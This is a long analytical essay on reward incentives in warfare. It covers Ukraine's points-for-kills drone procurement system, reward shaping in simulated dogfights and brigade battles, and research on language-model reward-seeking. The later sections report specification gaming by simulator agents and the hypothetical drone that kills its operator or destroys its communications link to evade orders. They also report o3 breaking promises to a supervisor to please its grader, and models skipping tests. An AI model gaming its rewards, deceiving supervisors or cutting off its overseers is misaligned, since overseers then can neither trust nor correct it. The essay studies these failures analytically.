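A crew uploads video of its strike to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' main battlefield information system. Reviewers in Kyiv check the time stamps and the damage, classify the target as hit or destroyed, and credit the crew's unit with points. In 2025 the government gave this job to Brave1, its defence-technology agency, according to UNITED24 Media. The Defence Ministry publishes a ranking of units by points earned. Units spend their points through Brave1 Market, a website that offered more than 1,600 products in 2025, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian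 soldiers, win points*. They order directly from manufacturers and can leave reviews, and the ministry pays.

In the market's first year, units ordered about $1 billion of equipment. More than 400 units received around 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare or reconnaissance systems (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). Units may not have used points for all of it, because the market also accepts Ukrainian currency (Petrov, *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*). Most of the growth was recent, since orders made with points came to only about $96 million at the end of October 2025 (Barker, 2025, *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*).

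Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, gave some of the prices in a June 2025 video. A basic exploding drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera 4.5, and a Vampire, a heavy six-rotor bomber, 43. About nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range, according to The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026). At that rate, a crew would use ten basic drones, worth 13 points, to kill one soldier. The kill would earn back 15 per cent of those points at its original value of 2 points, 46 per cent at 6 points and 92 per cent at 12. This estimate is rough because the failure rate and the prices come from different years, but it suggests that the later increases let an average crew nearly replace the drones it used.

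In The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025), Fedorov described the result as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill infantry with. This sends equipment to crews who have shown they can use it. But a unit's score also depends on how many Russians come within range and how well they jam its drones, so a skilled unit in a quiet or heavily jammed sector could fall behind. The ordinary supply system continues alongside the market, which limits the harm. In May 2026 Brave1 awarded 914,101 points, of which one unit, the security service's special operations centre, earned 11 per cent.

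### Which values applied when

The government has often changed the point values, and published accounts disagree about the numbers and dates. The table gives the most likely sequence.

| Period | Infantryman killed | Drone operator killed | Tank destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| April 2025 | 6 | not reported | 40 |
| June 2025 | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| October 2025 | 12 | 25 | 40 |
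| Mid-2026 | 12 | twice an infantryman | 40 |

Barker dates the first rise in points for infantry, from 2 to 6, to October 2024. But UNITED24 Media called the rise recent in April 2025, and Fedorov told Shuster that spring that he had raised the value from 4 a few weeks earlier. A rise in two steps, to 4 and then to 6, would reconcile most of these accounts, but this is a guess.

The second rise, to 12 points, probably came in May or June 2025. Brovdi explained it in a video on 12 June, according to Low (2025), and Barker values a strike on two soldiers on 19 July at up to 24 points. Laichter puts the doubling in September, and The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* puts it in the autumn, but both accounts date from 2026.

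The number of points for a tank is less clear. In the June video Brovdi said that a destroyed tank now earned 8 points instead of 40, and a multiple rocket launcher at most 10 instead of 50. *Eliminating enemy drone pilots to become priority for Unmanned Systems Forces* quotes him that month as saying that killing a drone operator earned 25 points, the same as six tanks. That implies about 4 points a tank, perhaps the value of a damaged one. But by the end of October Barker reported 40 points for a tank, and Brave1's director gave the same figure in mid-2026.

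The government probably raised the value again during 2025, because Barker also gives up to 70 points for a rocket launcher, which is more than either earlier list allowed. Officials may instead have been quoting an old list, as Brave1 seems to have done around the middle of 2025 when it told the BBC that an infantryman was worth 6. The Washington Post reported in May 2026 that the values are now classified, so the figures officials still mention in public may be out of date.

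### Why the values changed

A tank was worth nearly seven times as many points as an infantryman in April 2025, but only two thirds as many in June. Russia had pulled its vehicles out of drones' reach and was sending infantry forward alone or in twos and threes, some in coats that hid their body heat. Brovdi said that drone units were not clearing these men fast enough and that the points should encourage pilots to target them.

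Drone operators are valuable targets because killing one can prevent many later attacks. In April 2026 the ministry announced that killing an operator would earn twice as many points as killing an infantryman, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reported this as new. But ten months earlier, Brovdi's figure for an operator was already 25 points, slightly more than twice the 12 for an infantryman, so the ministry may only have confirmed or restored an existing rule.

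In late 2025, a Ukrainian crew earned 120 points for capturing a soldier with a drone's help, ten times as many as for killing him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. On points alone, a crew certain of a kill should attempt a capture instead if the chance of success is better than one in ten. Colombia's 2007 directive also ranked captures above kills, but Ukraine awards points for both on the same scale, which gives crews a much clearer reason to accept a surrender.

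Later changes also gave units points for spotting targets that another unit then hits, and for using ground robots to carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) reports that a robot evacuation earns more points than a strike on an infantry position. In March 2026 the ministry added snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones. It also introduced a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, according to the *Updated e-Points system* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry has also planned to adjust points for the range of a strike, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. On 4 December 2026 it announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for hitting jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, rather than the older piston-engined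 type.

This growth is one answer to the problem in Holmström and Milgrom's model. The government has mostly started to reward the neglected work too, rather than weaken the reward for killing infantry. This is possible where a camera can record the result, as when a wounded man arrives on a robot. Al-Majdalani worries about slower work that is harder to score, such as holding an exposed position or repairing equipment. The innovation multiplier has a different weakness, because someone has to judge what is new, and units will learn what that person likes.

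Frequent revision lets the government correct a bad point value within weeks, whereas Abrams never revised the American metrics in Vietnam. However, Al-Majdalani points out that a unit may organise itself around what earns points and be badly suited to the war when the values change. He wants commanders to debate each change as a strategic decision. The Ukrainian cabinet already provides some political control by agreeing the values, but secrecy makes it harder for anyone outside the government to judge them.

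### What the video proves

Verification is the programme's greatest improvement on the body count. The Washington Post reports that a unit must support each claim with at least two videos. In one example from April 2026, the attack drone's own camera shows a soldier raising his hands and running before the picture cuts out. A second drone then films him lying still. The second video avoids the problem that Air Force interpreters had with blinded cameras in Laos.

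The founder of one Ukrainian drone unit told Shuster that the scheme prevents units from giving the high command false numbers. The reviewers work in Kyiv, outside the units they check, so a unit can't decide whether its own kills count, which Colombian soldiers could do.

Video can show that a drone hit a person without showing whether he was a soldier. When Fedorov played Shuster a recording of a night strike worth 6 points, the target was little more than a white blob on the thermal camera. The soldiers in Kunar who attacked girls cutting grass also had their targets in view. Such a mistake is less likely along Ukraine's front line, where civilians are rarer than they were on Afghan hillsides. But none of the lists that officials have described includes a deduction for hitting a civilian or for killing someone who is trying to surrender. The footage could help investigators find such cases,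 but only if reviewers look for them and pass them on.

The reviewers also have many claims to check. Mills reports in *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* that, according to the Ukrainian government, video confirmed nearly 820,000 hits on Russian targets in 2025, or about 2,250 a day. Publishing the share of claims that the reviewers reject, and how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first, would make that total easier to trust.

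### Did higher points cause more kills?

Fedorov's best-known claim is that kills doubled within a month of the rise to 6 points. This is weak evidence that the rise had so large an effect, because Fedorov was promoting a programme he had devised, and his ministry set the values and ran the scheme that counted the results. He also gave more than one account of the change, so the reward may have risen by half, from 4 points, or tripled, from 2. Higher points may well have had some effect, because crews choose among targets and drones are scarce.

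There was no comparison group, and the count could have doubled for other reasons. The government raises a target's value when the target becomes more common or more dangerous, and it raised the value of infantry while Russia was relying on them more. Crews would probably have killed more infantry even at the old value. They also had more reason to send in footage of kills they would have made anyway. A tired crew might not bother to find and upload a recording for 2 points, so a higher value can make confirmed kills rise faster than deaths.

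A later claim has similar problems. Officials told The Guardian that drone teams in the programme killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice as many as the previous October, partly because of the rise to 12 points. Many more units had joined between those dates, although the comparison does allow for Russian losses tending to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less cover. The Guardian reported that the number of drone units had risen from 95 in August to 400, whereas UNITED24 Media reported more than 400 units, about 95 per cent of drone formations, by the summer. The Guardian's "95" may be a percentage mistaken for a count.

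Ukraine could easily test the effect by introducing a new point value a month early for half the units, chosen at random, and comparing their results with the other half's. It would also need to check whether kills of other targets fell, since a crew that switches from artillery to infantry may not have done more for the defence.

### Another crossover point

Even if the points do cause more kills, those kills are useful only if they bring Ukraine closer to what it wants. In January 2026 Zelensky said that the best level of Russian losses would be about 50,000 a month, because Russia could not replace that many. MACV's crossover point rested on the same idea. According to The Kyiv Independent, Fedorov, by then defence minister, described the aim as killing 50,000 Russians a month. That is a much more demanding target, since losses normally include the wounded.

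Ukrainian officials said that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026, and that Russia was losing more men than it could mobilise for the fifth month in a row. The commander of the Achilles drone regiment had put Russian recruitment at about 25,000 a month in October 2025. If that was still correct, losses to drones exceeded recruits by about 10,200. But Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that Ukraine's figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to fight. If 29 per cent of the April casualties returned, the excess would disappear. (Losses to other weapons would add to it.)

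Independent analysts think the losses matter but are not decisive. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said Russia could not build up reserves while losing men at this rate. He also said that killing infantry would not be enough to win, and that Ukraine was working to regain its advantage in drones and to strike further behind the front. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security thought that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but would not run out of them, and that the size of its force was changing little.

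Russia is trying to take territory, so it can reduce its losses only by attacking less, which would itself be a success for Ukraine. The United States lacked this advantage in Vietnam, where the enemy could refuse battle without giving up his aims. Because Russia's aim is territory, Ukraine can measure its effectiveness by movements of the front, as the Americans could in 1972, and compare them with the points its units earn. In 2025 Russia took 4,336 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine.

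### Disputed hits and disabled vehicles

The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. A soldier called Dymytro complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Stun, a drone commander in the Achilles regiment, told Barker that units had argued in online chats over who had hit a vehicle first. *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare* describes several teams launching drones at the same two soldiers, which it calls competing for the kill.

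Some of this behaviour makes military sense. Russian crews can recover and repair a disabled tank, so destroying it may be worth another drone. Sending several drones after one target can also be reasonable when nine in ten strikes fail. Waste occurs when a unit attacks a wreck that nobody could repair, or keeps its position secret from a neighbouring unit that might take the credit. Nobody has published an estimate of how often either happens, and a few interviews are not enough to produce one.

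Other problems come from gaps in the list. Red, a pilot who works with Stun, said his team was lining up to attack an armoured vehicle when another team hit it. The vehicle had been towing a log raft for crossing rivers, so Red's team burned the raft, which earned no points. Other soldiers complained that they had destroyed valuable equipment that was not on the list. Barker also reports that some infantry units set up drone teams to join the scheme. That may have been what the government wanted, or it may have taken men from trenches that were already short of them.

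The raft is also modest evidence that crews do useful work without points. Stun said his unit went where it was needed. His regiment's commander, Yuriy Fedorenko, told The Guardian that orders sometimes required his crews to destroy targets with low values, and that the task came first. Another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, said the competition stopped as soon as the Russians began an offensive. Commanders have a reason to tell journalists this, and Achilles ranked sixth in the country in September 2025, so it was not neglecting its score. The claim is still plausible, because crews whose own lives depend on stopping an assault have a strong reason to ignore the points while it lasts. They have a weaker reason on an ordinary day, when they are choosing between two targets.

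The form of the reward probably helps too. Units spend their points on equipment, which is worth most to people who want to keep fighting, whereas Colombian soldiers earned leave and cash for themselves. But a battalion commander said in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) that Ukrainian operators also regularly receive money for destroyed equipment, depending on their unit's command. A high place in the ranking also attracts private donations, on which many units rely.

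### Procurement or a game?

Joe Murphy, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in the journal *International Politics* in 2026 that the programme is best understood as an innovation in procurement and logistics. In his view, critics who say it turns killing into play are borrowing ideas from debates about American drone strikes, which were part of a very different kind of war. He accepts that the programme raises moral, psychological and legal questions.

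Supply has become considerably faster. Fedorov said purchases took about ten days to arrive, though some commanders complained to Barker of delays. An American officer in Germany told Shuster that the US Army could take years to order and receive new weapons. Low (2026) reports in *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* that, according to Brave1's chief executive, the time to develop, test and deliver new technology had fallen from six months to one.

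Murphy's argument explains the market better than the points. The government could have given every drone unit an equal budget to spend on the same website, and units would still have quickly received the equipment they wanted. Instead, it made the budget depend on verified strikes, and Fedorov has said that he watches motivation change when he changes the values. The programme is both a procurement system and an incentive scheme, and most of the risk comes from the incentives.

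Some of the unease comes from inside the armed forces. Pavlo Yelizarov, whose unit at first refused to take part, thought a professional army should have its own ways of judging strikes and distributing drones. He also warned that publishing the rankings let Russia see which units to attack first. He later joined and admitted that the scheme had made drone warfare more efficient. Gyunduz Mamedov, who advises the Ukrainian forces on the ethics of drone warfare, fears that such systems make the war feel less real to the people fighting it.

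The head of the British armed forces, Sir Rich Knighton, visited Ukrainian headquarters near the front in the summer of 2026. He watched staff assess each claimed kill and add it to daily, weekly and monthly totals on a large screen. The total rose by eight in two hours. *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* (Parker, 2026) reports that he admired the Ukrainians' resolve but was uncomfortable with what he saw as the glamorising of killing. His discomfort suggests that an ally might copy the market without displaying kill totals, but it is not evidence that the points make crews fight worse or break the law.

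### Does the footage train targeting models?

Units can already earn points with weapons that choose when to fire. Some have experimented with such systems, and when Shuster asked about them, Fedorov replied that "a kill is a kill". The government also gives points for strikes with AI guidance, which encourages units to adopt it. But the developer of the Vampire drone told Shuster that his company had the technology for fully autonomous targeting and would not release it without a solid way of preventing errors.

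It is less clear whether the footage that earns points also trains such weapons. Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom with the American company Palantir in January 2026 so that defence companies could train and test their models securely, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026) in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. More than 100 companies have access. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes visual and thermal images of aerial targets, which companies use mainly to build interceptor drones. It does not mention footage from the points programme, so there is no public evidence that verified strike videos feed the Dataroom.

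A connection with a separate platform, Avengers Labs, is more plausible. It holds 5 million labelled frames of infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft, most of them from DELTA, according to InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026). Crews upload strike videos to DELTA to claim points, but DELTA also carries video from reconnaissance drones, and the ministry has not said which recordings the frames come from. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers Labs, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

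If strike videos make up much of that collection, the points could affect which targets a model learns to recognise. Crews would upload many clips of infantry and few of rafts, and would have little reason to upload footage of missed strikes or of people they decided not to attack. A model trained mostly on such clips would have few examples of civilians. Developers could correct this by adding reconnaissance footage and labelling the people in it who were not targets. The ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, but that figure does not measure how often the system marks a civilian or an empty bush as a target.

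## Reward functions in simulated combat

Ukrainian drone crews know what the war is for, and some destroy targets that earn no points. A program that learns to fight in a simulator is guided only by its score. Several military research teams have published their scoring rules, so readers can compare what the teams rewarded with what their programs learned to do.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs, called agents, flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one gun fights. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2021) reports that the winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. Lockheed Martin's agent came second and also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor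 course 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes each term of the reward functions used to train Lockheed's agent.

The organisers' simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

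damage = (3000 − d) / 2500

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost.

The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, which a pilot has to judge by eye. Five fights under these conditions are weak evidence about real air combat, but they show how closely an agent's tactics follow its score.

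### Sparse and dense rewards

The simulator rewarded an agent only for the damage it did. This is a sparse reward, meaning most actions earn nothing. At 1,000 feet the cone is about 35 feet across, and an untrained agent moving the controls at random will almost never hold another aircraft inside it, so it gets no sign that one turn was better than another. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) treats average learning as climbing a slope. With a sparse reward, the slope is nearly flat unless the learner's actions are already close to the rewarded ones.

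Delay makes the problem worse. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step the agent has to wait for it. Lockheed's engineers set γ to 0.99, and the policies that flew the aircraft acted 50 times a second. The reward for a hit ten seconds away was therefore multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which left less than 1 per cent of its value.

A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every step. Reward shaping means adding such feedback to a sparse reward. With advice from fighter pilots, the Lockheed team wrote shaped rewards for three flying policies and trained each separately. One tried to reach the "control zone" behind the opponent, where the opponent cannot shake it off. The other two were shooters, one conservative and one aggressive. A fourth policy chose one of these three policies ten times a second.

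| What the reward covered, at each step | Control-zone policy | Shooters |
|---|---|---|
| Position | +1 behind the opponent and pointing at it; −1 when head-on or with the opponent behind | 0 when pointing at the opponent from any side; −1 when pointing directly away |
| Opponent in the agent's gunsight | up to +3 | up to +3 (conservative) or +4 (aggressive) |
| Agent in the opponent's gunsight | down to −3 | down to −3 or −4 |
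| Flying too low | down to −4 | down to −4 |
| Closing in from behind | a bonus that grew with speed | none |
| Getting too close behind | down to −2 | none |

A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of a few fights, and the team adjusted the reward terms until the behaviour looked right. This added some of pilots' unwritten knowledge to the reward, but only where the recordings showed a problem.

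The engineers also made rewards easier to earn. They started many of the shooters' practice fights with one aircraft already in the other's sights, and gave both aircraft ten times the normal health so that the shooting lasted longer. Agents faced easy opponents first and harder ones once they were winning more than half their fights.

### Why the agents attacked head-on

The position term explains much of the difference in tactics. The control-zone policy scored −1 for meeting the opponent head-on, the same as for having the opponent on its tail. The shooters' version of the term ignored the agent's position relative to the opponent's tail, so a head-on pass scored 0, the highest possible score. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Against the human pilot, the combined agent took aggressive shots from the front and side.

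Both aircraft can fire in a head-on pass. The conservative shooter's values of +3 for a shot and −3 for being in the other aircraft's sights cancel out if both sides aim equally well. The tactic therefore favours whoever aims more precisely, probably the program that corrects its course 50 times a second.

US Air Force training rules forbid pilots to make head-on gun attacks in practice fights, because the two jets could collide. The organisers' damage formula ignored the direction of attack, and the shooters' reward had no penalty for passing too close. Whether the shooters' head-on attacks count as specification gaming is debatable. Lockheed's engineers knew about the attacks and kept the shooters because they won fights, and a pilot in a real war might take the same shot. The agent broke no rule it had been given, but pilots had learned a limit that the score left out.

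### Removing terms from the reward

Pope and colleagues also tried different rewards for the policy that chose among the other three. One version was rewarded only through the two gunsight terms. The version they entered in the final added small penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low. Each version fought 100 times against each of three opponents.

| Reward for the choosing policy | Wins | Losses | Draws |
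|---|---|---|---|
| Gunsight terms only | 150 | 59 | 91 |
| Gunsight, pointing and altitude terms | 191 | 57 | 52 |

The two versions lost about equally often, but the first ran out of time in many more fights, as one would expect if the pointing penalty mainly helped the agent reach a firing position.

The comparison is imperfect because one of the flying policies had an extra week of training in the first version, and because the team chose its final entry as the best of 13 versions, so luck probably inflated its result. In another pair of versions, one extra day of training raised wins minus losses by 18, while the difference in this comparison is 43. However, two later versions with all four terms and different starting positions also did clearly better than the version with gunsight terms alone.

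### From the simulator to a real aircraft

The trials prepared the way for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, in which learning agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit and could take over. The agents now had to follow the training rules that human pilots follow, and DARPA said in 2024 that they had not broken any.

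Putting people in both aircraft changed the agents' objective more than their skill. In 2020 a team could ignore the danger of collision, but with people aboard, the programme had to treat safe distances as a fixed limit rather than as one more term in the reward to weigh against hits. Distance and angle work as fixed limits because an aircraft can measure both, at least in a practice fight where the other side cooperates.

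Moving an agent to different hardware can change its behaviour even if its reward stays the same. Lockheed's team found that identical networks on different graphics processors gave outputs that differed by around a millionth. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes accumulated enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by truncating the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two.

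### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping can change which policy scores best. Lockheed's control-zone reward gave an agent 1 point per step for staying behind its opponent. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, receiving that point forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Shooting the opponent down ends the fight and stops the points, and the published reward terms include no bonus for winning. In principle, an agent could therefore score more by trailing its opponent just out of gun range than by shooting it down. The team avoided most of this problem by giving the policy selector a different reward, in which good positions gave no points by themselves and hits counted most.

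In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to give an agent hints without this side effect. The designer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), which expresses how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves into a better position gains points, and one that gives up the position loses them again. Over a fight of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

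[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting state fixes Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, the other term vanishes. All policies then gain or lose the same amount from a given start, so the best policy without the hints is still the best with them. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of extra reward can guarantee this in every environment.

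The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, whereas a real training run stops at whatever policy it has found. Potential-based hints also preserve the faults of the original reward. They would have helped an agent learn to dogfight faster, but the organisers' damage formula would still have rewarded head-on attacks just as much.

### An Army brigade in a strategy game

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory trained an "artificial commander" to direct a brigade in *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game. They redrew the map to resemble a real desert and adjusted the game's units to stand for tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft. The Blue force had to cross a wadi (a dry river valley) with few crossing points, defeat the Red force and take control of certain places. The team later built the same scenario in OpSim, a military planning simulator, with a different reward.

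| Event | *StarCraft II* | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the wadi | +10 | none |
| Retreating across it | −10 | none |
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 | +1 (+0.5 if damaged) |
| Own unit destroyed | −10 | −1 (−0.5 if damaged) |
| Distance from the goal | none | −0.01 per km at each step |

The penalty for retreating works much like a potential function in reward shaping. Without it, the agent could have crossed back and forth, collecting 10 points each time. But the far bank keeps its value when the battle ends, so the 10 points are part of the agent's objective rather than only guidance toward it.

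These numbers also set trade-offs that a human commander might reject. Crossing was the first purpose of the operation, but if the bonus for it was awarded only once, it was worth no more than one destroyed enemy unit. A commander who crossed without a fight would then score 10, while one who stayed on the near bank, destroyed five units and lost three would score 20.

In *StarCraft II*, the trained agent scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units. The human played only 10 battles, while the agent played 100 and had needed more than 40 million training steps to reach that level.

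The baseline for the OpSim agent was a set of rules that military experts had written from doctrine. Across 100 simulated battles, the agent reduced Blue's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. It fought only with its most lethal units (tank companies and infantry in armoured vehicles) and kept the vulnerable ones away from the enemy. A human officer might well approve of that plan, but the comparison covers only casualties, and the brigade's task was to reach an objective. An agent that destroyed the enemy from a distance and reached the objective late would do just as well on this measure.

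The OpSim reward included a penalty for being far from the goal, but its weight depended on the length of a time step. A force 10 kilometres away lost 0.1 points a step, so ten steps of delay counted as much as one destroyed unit. If engineers halved the length of a step to make the simulation more precise and left the reward alone, the same delay would count twice as much relative to soldiers' lives, even though nobody had decided that speed mattered more.

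Goecks and colleagues also found a clear case of specification gaming in early experiments, when the agent discovered a simulator fault that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. They warn that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone studies the trained agent's behaviour. Total reward could not have revealed this fault, because a tank that reaches the enemy by driving through a cliff earns the same points as one that uses the road. The researchers note that learning agents can therefore help find faults in a simulator.

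Goecks and colleagues were more worried that trained agents will sacrifice units if this raises the final score. They penalized losses to prevent this, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. An agent sacrifices units too readily if the penalty is too small and may refuse to fight if it is too large. Battlefield experience does not provide one correct value, because the number of losses a commander will accept depends on the operation's purpose. They suggest adding terms that reflect the commander's intent, but those terms would need weights too.

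An agent's tactics can depend not only on how points are awarded but also on the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. Goecks and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Boron and Darken trained agents for small simulated battles and found that the discount factor affected which principles of war the agents followed, such as concentrating their forces. Engineers may choose the discount factor to make learning stable, but it can also determine how patient the agent is in command.

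### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known story about a combat reward function is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade strikes. After engineers began deducting points for this, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The story spread around the world within days, but the Air Force denied that it had run such a simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The story is evidence that an informed officer worried about this kind of failure, but it does not show that such a failure has happened.

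The scenario is sound as a thought experiment. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for striking each of ten sites, and the operator forbids strikes on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 60, and one that first kills the operator and then strikes every site scores 100. A penalty of 30 for killing the operator lowers that score to 70, which is still higher than the score for obeying. A penalty of 50 lowers it to 50, so obeying scores higher, unless the drone can cut its link to the operator by destroying a tower that carries no penalty.

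An agent could learn this only if its simulator included an operator and a tower that it could attack, and if it tried attacking them during training. The simulators in the AlphaDogfight and Army experiments included neither. Engineers could also remove the incentive without adding any penalties. In the story, silence from the operator counts as permission. If the drone earned points only for strikes the operator had approved, killing the operator would earn it nothing. It might still gain by misleading the operator about a target if it could affect what the operator sees.

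Colijn and Podar describe a similar failure, also invented, in which a unit's commanders try to recall a weapon as a situation calms down, but it carries on because its objective is to "defend at all costs". The documented cases from military simulators, such as the tanks on impassable ground, are less dramatic but arise in the same way.

### Do agents learn to seek reward?

An agent can exploit a faulty score without knowing that it is being scored, but some language models appear to take their scoring into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

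Such a model is hard to identify, because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

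| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be honest, and mostly was when it believed the grader favored honesty. Comparing two copies matters because a single set of documents might only have made honesty more prominent in the model's training. In tests of coding style, the model also sided more with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less.

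These results come mainly from one company's training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 blog post, vigji tried to reproduce them on Olmo 3, an openly published model, and did not find the effect. The amount or type of training may explain the difference, but reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip". The model may do this from habit, without any idea of a grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built games without being told to. This doesn't establish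 that the models were thinking about their scores.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to use such measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. Højmark and colleagues, for example, expect further training to make models seek reward more, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments.

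*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a related purpose. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where the covariance is positive if behaviour with the trait tends to earn more. Suppose an agent makes half its attacks head-on, and these earn 6 points on average while its other attacks earn 4. The covariance is 0.5 and the average reward is 5, so if training favours attacks in proportion to their reward, the head-on share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one round. The reward function does not have to mention head-on attacks at all. In the study's first experiment, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it went along with better actions and rarer when it went along with worse ones. If no available action had the trait, it could not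 spread.

That experiment used a simple table of actions, not a language model, so its result should carry over to combat agents fairly well. To predict an agent's habits, a designer should look at everything that tends to accompany a high score in the simulator, including behaviour that would be dangerous or useless outside it.

The findings on o3 apply much less to Lockheed's flying policies. Each policy was a network with a single layer of 12,288 artificial neurons that turned data about two aircraft into control movements. Its inputs included nothing about a grader, and it had only one task, so an idea of being graded would not have improved its score. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can take high-scoring actions without representing reward at all. They cite an experiment that is a closer comparison for such a controller. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always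 at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A dogfighting agent could similarly come to depend on the perfect position data in its simulator and fail when a real sensor gives it a rough estimate.

The risk of reward-seeking is greater when a language model plans the operation, because it can read about its own testing and reason about what its assessors want. Armed forces already use language models to suggest courses of action, as in Maven. A model that has learned to please its grader might propose whatever its assessors tend to approve, and its score in an exercise would then be a poor guide to the quality of its plans in a war.

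## Test criteria and rules for autonomous weapons

A program that wins in a simulator must still pass a test with written criteria before an armed force fields it. The best-known American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version.

According to an article in Lawfare, the directive only determines when a weapon with a certain degree of autonomy needs extra review. It doesn't ban any type of weapon. People have often misread it. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls that campaigners seemed to imagine a secret stock of killer robots, while many people in the Pentagon believed the rules prohibited autonomous weapons.

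### What Directive 3000.09 requires

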